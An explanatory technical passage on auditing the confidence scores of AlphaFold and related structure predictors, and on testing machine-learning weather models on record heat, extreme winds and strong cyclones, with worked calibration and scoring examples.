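The test compares the predicted and experimental structures using the distances from each residue to all the others within 15 ångströms of it in the experimental structure. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. The test measures each distance in both structures and finds the percentage of distances that differ by less than 0.5 Å, 1 Å, 2 Å and 4 Å. The residue's score is the average of these four percentages. For example, if a residue has 20 others within 15 Å, the two structures might differ by less than 0.5 Å for 8 of the distances,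 less than 1 Å for 14, less than 2 Å for 18 and less than 4 Å for all 20. The percentages are then 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the residue scores 75.

During training, the developers can calculate this result for the network's predictions because they have the experimental structures. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that a separate part of the network learns to predict the result from the network's internal description of each residue. This part then estimates the result for new proteins.

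| pLDDT | Usual label |
|---|---|
| 90 or more | Very high confidence |
| 70 to 90 | Confident |
| 50 to 70 | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Very low confidence |

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) explains DeepMind's choice of cut-offs for the confidence score. Where the score is above 90, about 80% of the side chains (the parts of amino acids that stick out from the chain) point in the right direction. Where it is above 70, the path of the chain is generally correct.

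A residue's pLDDT score estimates the share of its distances to nearby residues that AlphaFold predicted correctly, averaged over four error tolerances. A score of 90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. Because only residues within 15 Å count, the score also gives little information about how distant parts of the protein fit together. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which describes the public collection of predictions, therefore recommends pLDDT for judging confidence within a single domain, a part of the chain that folds into its own compact shape.

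### The predicted aligned error

AlphaFold has a second confidence output, the predicted aligned error, for the arrangement of domains. If the predicted and experimental structures are aligned so that residue A matches in position and orientation, the error for residue B is its distance from its true place. The network learns to predict this distance during training. For a new protein, it gives an expected error for every pair of residues, up to a limit of about 32 Å.

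AlphaFold condenses these errors into the pTM, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the TM-score, a standard measure of how well two whole structures match. On 151 long chains from outside the training set, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the pTM and the actual TM-score. Some of the worst disagreements were real failures, while others looked like plausible alternative shapes of the same protein.

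A low expected error means that AlphaFold is confident in one arrangement, but the protein may still take another when it binds to something.

### Reading both scores on a two-domain protein

Suppose AlphaFold predicts a protein of 300 residues with these invented scores:

| Part | Residues | Average pLDDT |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 1–120 | 94 |
| Linker | 121–140 | 48 |
| Domain 2 | 141–300 | 91 |

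The expected error is about 2 Å between residues of the same domain and 25 Å between residues of different domains. Each domain probably has the right shape, but the prediction gives almost no information about how the two are placed relative to each other. The predicted structure still shows them at one particular angle, because the output has to include a position for every residue. A biologist could use the structure of either domain alone, but should not design a drug to fit the predicted gap between them.

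The protein's average pLDDT is 89, just short of the top band, so a user who saw only the average would miss the problem. If domain 2 turned by even 10 degrees, a residue 50 Å from the hinge would move by almost 9 Å, but the distances inside the domain would not change, so most of the pLDDT would stay the same.

Combining the scores can hide the same problem. *CONFIDE* (2025) describes how Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, ranks its candidate structures by adding 80% of the pLDDT to 20% of the pTM, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate with a pLDDT of 0.90 and a pTM of 0.50 scores 0.82. One with a pLDDT of 0.82 and a pTM of 0.80 scores 0.816 and ranks second, though its overall arrangement is much more likely to be right.

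### The audit procedure

1. Collect experimental structures that became public after the model's training data ended. According to *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, AlphaFold 3 trained on structures deposited before October 2021. Report proteins with close relatives in the training data separately, because the model may have memorised the relative.
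2. Predict every structure under the usual held-back-answers rules, with the definition of an error fixed in advance, such as a residue more than 2 Å out of place.
3. Group the residues by score and calculate the average measured accuracy in each group.
4. Compare pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in the same way, to see how much of the disagreement comes from experiments and from the protein's own flexibility.
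5. Repeat step 3 for kinds of protein that might behave differently.

A common summary of step 3 is the expected calibration error. If group b contains n_b of the N residues, it is

Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in b − average measured accuracy in b|.

Step 5 is necessary because a small group of residues can have badly calibrated scores without affecting this number much. In an invented sample of 10,000 residues, 500 belong to proteins that change shape, and AlphaFold's scores average 95 both for those 500 and for the other 9,500. The measured accuracy is 60 for the 500 and 96 for the rest, which averages 94.2 overall. The calibration error is therefore less than one point for the whole sample but 35 points for the proteins that change shape.

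CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a competition held every two years since 1994, is a stricter version of this test. The organisers obtain the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to publish, and competitors predict the structures before they are public. Independent assessors then score the predictions. Competitors can't see the answers in advance, but the size of the test depends on how many unpublished structures laboratories can offer in one summer.

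### The original calibration

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains that AlphaFold had not trained on, with 2.76 million residues. The line that best fits the results is

measured accuracy = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9.

A pLDDT of 90 corresponds to an average measured accuracy of 88.9, and a pLDDT of 50 corresponds to 50.3, so the score is very close to correct on average. For individual residues, the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.73, so the score accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy, and many residues are much better or worse than their score.

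The reported margin of error for the slope, 0.001, is probably too small if the calculation treated residues as independent. When AlphaFold misplaces a loop, it gets all the residues in that loop wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to the 10,000 chains than to the 2.76 million residues. The test also covers only proteins with experimentally measured structures. AlphaFold gives a pLDDT above 90 to 36% of the residues in human proteins, and many of the rest have no experimental structure to compare with.

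### High scores and experimental maps

X-ray crystallography produces a map of where the electrons are in a crystal, and a crystallographer then fits a model of the protein into it. When AlphaFold disagrees with the published model, the mistake might be the crystallographer's. To avoid this problem, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, recalculated 102 maps without using the published models. The calculation started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

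Even so, the published models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. In a coral protein, six residues in a row scored above 90 and still missed the map. Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published model:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
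| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT clearly separates better-predicted residues from worse ones, but even in the top confidence band, large errors are twice as common as differences that large between two crystal structures of the same protein. Some of these errors aren't failures of pLDDT. The researchers aligned each whole prediction with the whole experimental structure, so a slightly rotated domain puts all its residues out of place, and pLDDT doesn't measure how domains are positioned relative to each other. When they smoothly bent the predictions towards the experimental structures, the errors shrank in every band.

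Their test of side chains avoids this problem. They attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone and compared the result with the map, leaving out residues with a pLDDT below 70. About 20% of the side chains differed from the published model by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% of all side chains were clearly incompatible with the map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%.

Residues that matter for the protein's function were predicted no more accurately. Of the 733 residues named in the publications on these structures, 53 (7%) were incompatible with the map. If such errors were independent, a pocket lined with 11 side chains would contain at least one 55% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but someone designing a drug for a pocket should still expect to find wrong side chains fairly often.

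Terwilliger and colleagues consider these rates consistent with DeepMind's calibration, so scores can be well calibrated and still leave more errors than a user can accept. Their sample is small and 86% of its residues score above 90, so the figures for the lower bands are less certain.

### Failures that come with a low score

Some proteins, or long stretches of them, are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. AlphaFold still predicts a shape for these regions, usually a loose ribbon, but gives them low confidence scores (pLDDT). The team tested pLDDT as a detector of disorder on 178,124 residues already known to be ordered or disordered. When one residue of each kind was picked at random, the disordered one had the lower pLDDT in about 90% of pairs, which was competitive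 with the best specialised program at the time.

A low score can also mean that the protein has a definite shape that AlphaFold failed to find. In one example, a long section that touches another protein had low scores and was mostly wrong, though the experiment showed a clear structure. Some segments take shape only when they bind to a partner, and AlphaFold was given only the single chain. Whether the protein lacks a definite shape or AlphaFold failed to find it, the low score correctly indicates that the prediction shouldn't be used.

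### Proteins with more than one fold

Some proteins switch between two folds as part of their function. RfaH, a bacterial protein with two domains, is a well-known example. When it binds to the machinery that copies genes, its second domain changes from a pair of helices into a barrel of flat strands.

For proteins that switch between two folds, methods based on AlphaFold usually predict one fold accurately and confidently but often fail to produce the other, according to *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations*. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports a test of 92 such proteins, using several versions of AlphaFold and methods designed to produce more varied structures. More than 280,000 predictions, about 3,000 per protein, captured the switch in only 32 of the 92 proteins (35%).

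Both folds of most of these proteins were probably in the training data, so AlphaFold may have predicted some of them correctly through memorisation. Outside the training data, it succeeded with one protein of seven, and that one closely resembled RfaH. This sample is too small to show that AlphaFold does worse on new proteins, because the result is compatible with any true success rate from below 1% to 58%. Individual cases are stronger evidence of memorisation. For example, the human protein BCCIP exists in two versions with completely different folds, and AlphaFold can struggle with a protein like this when its training data contains a relative with another fold.

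For a protein with more than one fold, a high pLDDT can be correct for the fold that AlphaFold found. The score does not show that another fold exists, and a biologist would learn of it only from an experiment under different conditions.

### Single mutations

Changing one amino acid can cause a disease without changing the protein's shape much. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 predicts these small changes better when its confidence score, pLDDT, is high. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was about the same at every level of pLDDT. AlphaFold did worse on mutations that deform the protein strongly, and this decline was steeper among structures with a pLDDT above 90.

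AlphaFold can score a structure highly and still miss the effect of a mutation, partly because of how the score is defined. Suppose a mutation changes the distances around it by 0.4 Å, and AlphaFold predicts the same structure with and without the mutation. If that structure is perfect for the original protein, every distance in the mutated one is still within 0.5 Å of the prediction, so the prediction deserves a score of 100 even though it misses the mutation's effect completely. The score applies to a single structure, and users go wrong when they treat it as a score for the difference between two structures, which AlphaFold does not provide.

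### Antibodies and other complexes

Most proteins work by attaching to others to form complexes. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the public AlphaFold database has gained almost two million predicted complexes that passed a confidence filter. If 5% of these predictions were wrong, the database would have gained about 100,000 incorrect structures.

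Complexes of an antibody with its target are especially hard to predict. AlphaFold relies on pairs of positions that changed together over evolution, but each person's immune system makes new antibodies within weeks, so these pairs are missing. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of the complexes in the 2024 round, particularly those with antibodies, were highly challenging. Each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly.

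*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) examines whether users can at least identify correct complexes from the scores. The scores ranked predictions well but weren't designed to be probabilities, so the paper converts them using isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of complexes have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and experiments confirm 30%, 26% and 55% of them. The curve can't fall from 30% to 26%, so it assigns the first two groups their average, a probability of 28%, and the third group 55%.

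This improved the agreement between stated and observed success on both antibody and general complexes, without retraining AlphaFold. But the correction needs experimental structures of the same kind of complex as the one being predicted. A curve fitted to general complexes could be far off for antibodies, and users could not tell this from the scores.

### Physically impossible binding sites

AlphaFold 3 also predicts where small molecules, such as drugs, attach to a protein. In a standard test, it places about 81% of them within 2 Å of the correct position without being told where the binding site is, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether these predictions depend on the forces that hold the molecule in place.

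Researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on altered versions of CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways: with glycine, which has no side chain to hold ATP; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; and with amino acids of opposite size or polarity.

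When the substituted amino acids were glycine, all four models left ATP in place. When they were phenylalanine, some models moved ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside a pocket that no longer had room for it, and some predicted structures contained overlapping atoms. When the original amino acids were replaced with ones that had opposite properties, the models again put ATP in the original site. Three of the four models behaved much the same on MEK1, a protein not in their training data.

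No laboratory measured these altered proteins, so the models' predictions are judged against a computer simulation of the physics. In the simulations, ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal enzyme, 42% with glycine and never with the other two replacements. The glycine test is weak evidence against the models because some binding remains possible.

Checking predictions against expert expectations would also have been unreliable. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which should stop it from binding. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site after the first group, which they describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, and adding a second reduced this to 6%.

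They then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes in the same three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. With the binding sites unaltered, 78% of the complexes with a confidence score above 80 had the molecule within 2 Å of its experimental position. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still did, and the share hardly depended on the confidence score. So a user could not have identified the impossible structures from the score.

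This is probably because AlphaFold starts by looking up related sequences and known structures. Changing 11 of some 300 amino acids barely changes the search results, and the model predicts nearly the same structure. A drug designer is unlikely to destroy a whole binding site, but single mutations that make a virus or a tumour resistant to a drug are a milder form of this change. Masters and colleagues recommend counting overlapping atoms, repeating predictions with different random seeds and running physical simulations before relying on a structure. Counting overlaps is a consistency check, since it needs no experimental structure.

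### CASP16, CASP17 and newer models

For single proteins, competitors in the 2024 CASP round did not miss the overall fold of any target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) calls structure prediction for single proteins and domains largely solved.

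In their announcement of the 2026 round, the organisers of CASP (2026) see signs of a plateau after the jumps of 2020 and 2022. They call immune complexes a major area of failure for current methods and report that predictions of small molecules are often less accurate than experiments. But they find that developers' accuracy estimates for their own protein structures are consistently reliable, and they no longer ask outside methods to estimate the accuracy of single-protein predictions. For the first time, they asked competitors to estimate their own accuracy on nucleic acids and on complexes with small molecules, where Masters and colleagues had found errors made with high confidence.

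The conference on these results opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and estimates of model accuracy. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their predictions. The report gives ranks but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the winners' success rate on antibodies was higher than the one groups achieved in 2024, when they predicted a quarter of the hard complexes correctly.

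Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by DeepMind's chief executive, said in February 2026 that its new system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with small molecules. This is the company's own figure, and higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better-calibrated confidence scores. For single proteins, the confidence scores of newer models seem to track accuracy about as well as AlphaFold's did in 2021. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the model's confidence score (pLDDT) and measured accuracy, compared with 0.73 for AlphaFold on a different set of proteins.

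### Finding the groups where a score fails

The calibration of AlphaFold's confidence scores holds for the mix of cases in the test. An overseer whose cases come from a different mix, such as a company that works only on antibodies, can't rely on that calibration. The scores don't show which groups are affected, because confident errors look the same as confident successes. Researchers know about fold switching because laboratories had measured both folds.

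An auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results, using features known in advance, such as whether an antibody is present. If the auditor tests many arbitrary groups, some would seem to fail by chance alone, just as some useless changes to Stockfish pass a test. Even a careful search may find nothing useful. Masters and colleagues compared protein families, the number of similar training examples, and the size and polarity of the molecules, but found no clear way to tell which complexes were prone to the failure.

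Experiments also limit how many groups anyone can check, because a laboratory may need months to determine each structure. CASP16 had a little over 150 targets in five categories, or about 30 per category if they were evenly spread. A success rate of 80% measured on 30 targets has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Testing only low-scoring predictions in the laboratory is the usual way to save effort, but it would never reveal errors in high-scoring ones. If 10% of a company's high-scoring predictions are seriously wrong, testing 50 of them chosen at random would reveal about five errors, with about a one in 200 chance of finding none.

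## Testing machine-learning weather models on rare and extreme events

Weather forecasters usually learn within days how good a forecast was, while biologists can wait months for an experiment to show whether a confident AlphaFold prediction was wrong. Forecasters can also compare each machine-learning forecast with one from a physics-based model, which works differently. Both advantages shrink for record heat and the strongest hurricanes, because a few years of forecasts contain few independent examples of these events.

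### Why a squared-error score favours smooth forecasts

The usual score for a weather map is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observation across all grid points. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm has a 20% chance of hitting a town with winds of 40 metres per second, and the wind will otherwise be 10, that average is 16 metres per second.

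| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 180 |
| 16 m/s | 144 |
| 40 m/s | 720 |

The best forecast by this score is 16 m/s, a wind speed that will not occur and that nobody would prepare for. On a map, averaging over the storm's possible locations turns it into a broad, weak patch.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called HRES, which simulates one possible future at high resolution. HRES can show a storm at full strength in the wrong place. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) then counts the mistake twice, once where HRES put the storm and once where the storm went, so a blurred forecast can have a lower RMSE.

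Forecasters can avoid the choice between blurring and guessing by issuing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together cover the likely outcomes. The standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average |member − observation| − ½ × average |member − other member|

The second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. If two members forecast 30°C and 34°C and the temperature reaches 35°C, the first term is 3 and the second is 1, so the score is 2. A single forecast of 32°C would score 3. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the ensemble matches the true range of outcomes, so training a network on CRPS does not favor forecasting only the average.

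Scores also depend on how hard the weather was to predict. The US National Hurricane Center therefore compares its errors with those of a simple baseline, which uses only a storm's current behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The US National Hurricane Center's errors in forecasting Atlantic hurricane intensity 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40–50% larger in 2025 than their five-year average, according to its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). But the baseline's errors were up to 90% larger than usual, so the forecasters' skill, which is measured relative to that baseline, stayed near its record high. Someone looking only at the raw errors would have concluded that the forecasters had got worse.

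### Where machine-learning models lead

Machine-learning models generally forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three machine-learning models with the physics-based model HRES over land in 2020. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). Huawei's Pangu-Weather did not, but all three did better than HRES on wind.

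Newer models have a larger lead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time tested. Its forecasts of a cyclone's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble's average error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days ahead.

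In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used machine-learning models in its operations for the first time. Cangialosi and colleagues found that DeepMind's model slightly beat the centre's official track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts and every consensus forecast, which combines several models, from 48 to 120 hours ahead. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October, NOAA, which runs the centre, rates the DeepMind model's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones.

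The results for intensity were closer. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about level with DeepMind's at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, regional physics-based models built for hurricanes did better than DeepMind's from 60 hours onwards. Over the three seasons to 2025, the official forecasts also caught more cases of rapid intensification than the models did. A storm intensifies rapidly when its winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day.

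These comparisons are fair in two ways. The centre compares models only on the forecasts that all of them made, so a model can't improve its score by skipping a difficult storm. It also uses only model runs that finished in time for its own forecast. For example, the midday run of the main American model finishes about an hour after the centre issues its midday forecast, so the comparison uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

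In interim figures for 2026 storm tracks up to 6 September, DeepMind's model was again ahead of all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are also co-authors of the DeepMind paper, so the people scoring this model are not independent of its developers. But they score tracks by the distance between a storm's forecast and recorded positions, which leaves little room for favouritism.

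### What 39 years of data can contain

Many machine-learning weather models learned from 1979–2017, the part of ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis that their developers set aside for training. A heatwave that a given place can expect once in 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring there each year. The chance that 39 years of data include at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 32%.

Training data would need to cover 299 years to have a 95% chance of including a 1-in-100-year event at a given place. Testing is even harder, because a single test year has only a 1% chance of including one.

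Researchers therefore pool data from many places. A thousand places should have about 390 such heatwaves in 39 years and ten in a single test year. How useful these numbers are depends on several assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, but each record is a single grid point at a single time. As they point out, one event can therefore count many times. If a typical heatwave broke the record at 500 neighbouring grid points on four days, about 80 heatwaves would account for the whole total. Their confidence intervals treat the records as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

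Another assumption is that the climate stays the same. In a stable climate, heat and cold records should be about equally common, but in 2020 heat records outnumbered cold records by about five to one. As the climate warms, what was once a 1-in-100-year heatwave becomes more common, and the training data contain too few examples for current forecasts.

Pooling extremes from different regions also assumes that the same physical processes cause them everywhere and that the network treats them alike. A temperature that would break every record in Siberia is normal for a summer day in the Sahara, but a heatwave may develop differently in the two regions.

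A record in these studies is much more common than a 1-in-100-year event. Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each calendar month. In a stable climate, any month has a 1 in 40 chance of being more extreme than the same month in the previous 39 years, so a typical place would set about three monthly heat records every ten years. Doing well on these records does not necessarily show that a model can forecast a once-in-a-century heatwave.

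### Removing the strongest storms from training

A more direct test is to hide extreme events from a model during training and see whether it can forecast them. Researchers call extremes that are physically possible but absent from the record gray swans. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using FourCastNet, an early machine-learning weather model:

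1. They removed every training sample in which the sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, because the lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. This cut out roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.
2. They made a control set of the same size by removing other samples at random and keeping the strong storms. If both versions failed, the smaller training set could be the reason.
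3. They made two more sets without strong storms in the western Pacific or in the North Atlantic only.
4. They trained five networks on each of these sets and five on the full data, starting from different random settings.
5. They tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

Each network took about a week to train on four powerful graphics processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. This much computation is a major obstacle to repeating the test on larger models.

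The networks trained on the full data or the control set forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The networks trained without strong tropical storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast pressures above 980 hectopascals for all five days, roughly a Category 3 storm, when a Category 5 was coming. When Sun and colleagues started forecasts from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training set, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

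Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. The networks trained without strong storms had about the same global RMSE as the others, predicted storm tracks about as well, and did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms. Nothing in the forecasts showed that they were wrong.

An auditor also could not have used a physics-based consistency check to identify which networks would miss a Category 5 storm. In a real cyclone, the wind speed and the slope of the pressure field must balance in a known way. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the failing networks broke this rule, but so did forecasts from the networks trained on the full data, to about the same degree.

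The networks did learn something from strong storms in other oceans. Those trained without strong storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as the full-data networks on 3 of 13 storms. But storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure can be just as low. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Pooling data from different regions therefore helps when the same process drives the storms, and similar pressure is not enough.

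GraphCast forecast a 2024 rainstorm in Dubai well, even though the storm was unprecedented there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* suggests that this was because the training data included similar events in other regions. Events can also be rare for reasons other than their strength. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024, but it did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

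Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of extreme event. They expect similar results from other models that learn in the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on the newest systems.

Developers might fill the gap in the training data with artificial storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would steer it towards the US East Coast. The resulting storm resembled Hurricane Sandy, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. Like adversarial attacks on Go programs, this method searches for damaging cases instead of waiting for them, but observations cannot confirm how a storm that never happened would have behaved.

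### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had lower errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed after five days.

The machine-learning models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. The errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record. A model that could never forecast above the old record would show this pattern, with an error of 1 degree when the record was beaten by 1 degree and 5 degrees when it was beaten by 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models have a soft limit of this kind because they can't extrapolate beyond their training data.

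Another explanation is that these models learned to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which underestimates extremes. Testing only on record-breaking events selects exactly those cases. It also favours models that forecast extremes often, because it leaves out their false alarms on ordinary days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured how much it matters. Zhang led the earlier study as well, so this is partly a re-examination of Zhang's own result. They tested HRES and three machine-learning models on records in 2022. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, their figures imply the following:

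| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

HRES caught about 263 more records than Aurora but raised about 878 more false alarms, so it gave better warnings if missing a record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind, HRES missed 62% of the records, while the three machine-learning models missed 90–96%.

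The ranking depended on the score. HRES generally came first on squared error over record events alone, which ignores false alarms, but last at longer lead times on a weighted squared error that also counts them. The weighted score is biased too, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss by the same margin, and it favours models trained on squared error.

They also separated how much information each forecast contained from how well its numbers matched the outcomes. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained slightly less, and most of the difference in scores came from the numbers being too high or too low. If this is right, forecasters could correct much of the problem, for example by warning of a record when GraphCast predicts a temperature slightly below it. *Towards Fair Comparisons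 of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper that Biegert also led, applied a similar correction and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Both analyses fitted the correction to the same events they scored, so they measure what the forecasts could achieve after a perfect adjustment, whereas a forecaster has to choose the adjustment before the event.

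When Zhang and colleagues varied the warning threshold, HRES still caught more records than GraphCast for the same share of false alarms. The results of Sun and colleagues' withheld-storm experiment are also harder to explain by the choice of score, because they trained all their networks on the same objective and varied only the storms in the training data. The records test therefore mixes two problems, smoothing and failure to extrapolate, and the withheld-storm experiment shows that at least one model does fail to extrapolate.

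### Ensembles

An ensemble trained to match the whole range of outcomes should suffer less from smoothing. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two of DeepMind's ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

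Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On these records, the average of each machine-learning ensemble had a typical error of 1.4–2.9 degrees, compared with 2.8–4.1 degrees for ECMWF's. In London in July 2022, the observed temperature was above every member of ECMWF's ensemble even in forecasts made 12 hours ahead, while the machine-learning ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

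Weather services routinely correct raw forecasts for known errors, and a simple statistical correction closed part of this gap by cutting ECMWF's share of fully missed records to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2, whose probabilities were still more accurate.

Ensemble size also matters for rare events. If an outcome has a 1% chance, a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. With 1,000 members, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 23,000. Alet and colleagues can run 1,000 members because their model needs far less computing than a physics-based one, and they report that the larger ensembles capture rare events better.

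ERA5 divides the world into squares about 28 km wide, too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds, so a model that copies it perfectly will make cyclones too weak, and using an ensemble doesn't fix this. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained their model on an expert-compiled database of the peak winds of nearly 5,000 cyclones. It predicted intensity more accurately than the specialised regional model they compared it with. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other ensemble models on 178 cyclones. The two operational ones beat ECMWF's ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than globally, but the storm intensities they predicted stayed close to ERA5's.

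Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year. They say the ensembles may still fail to extrapolate, and that their results show only that any such failure doesn't currently make them worse than ECMWF's at forecasting record heat.

### Two versions of the truth

Observations arrive within days, but at most grid points the "observed" temperature is a reconstruction. Wessel and colleagues compared two reconstructions from ECMWF, ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES data 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

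The ranking depended on which data the forecasts were checked against. Both DeepMind ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's against the HRES data, which their developers had used to adjust them. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better probabilities for records in forecasts three days ahead. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, ranked first when checked against ERA5 and last when checked against the HRES data.

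The researchers then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was 10% better for WeatherNext 2 and 7% better for GenCast than for ECMWF's ensemble. These advantages are smaller than the 24% and 21% measured against the HRES data. The station comparison is the most independent one, but it is not fully independent because both reconstructions also use the station measurements.

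An auditor should report which reference a result depends on, and repeat the test with direct measurements where they exist. Hurricane positions have a milder form of this problem, because the smoothed track that the National Hurricane Center settles on after each season can differ by 5–10 miles from where a well-observed storm was at a given hour.

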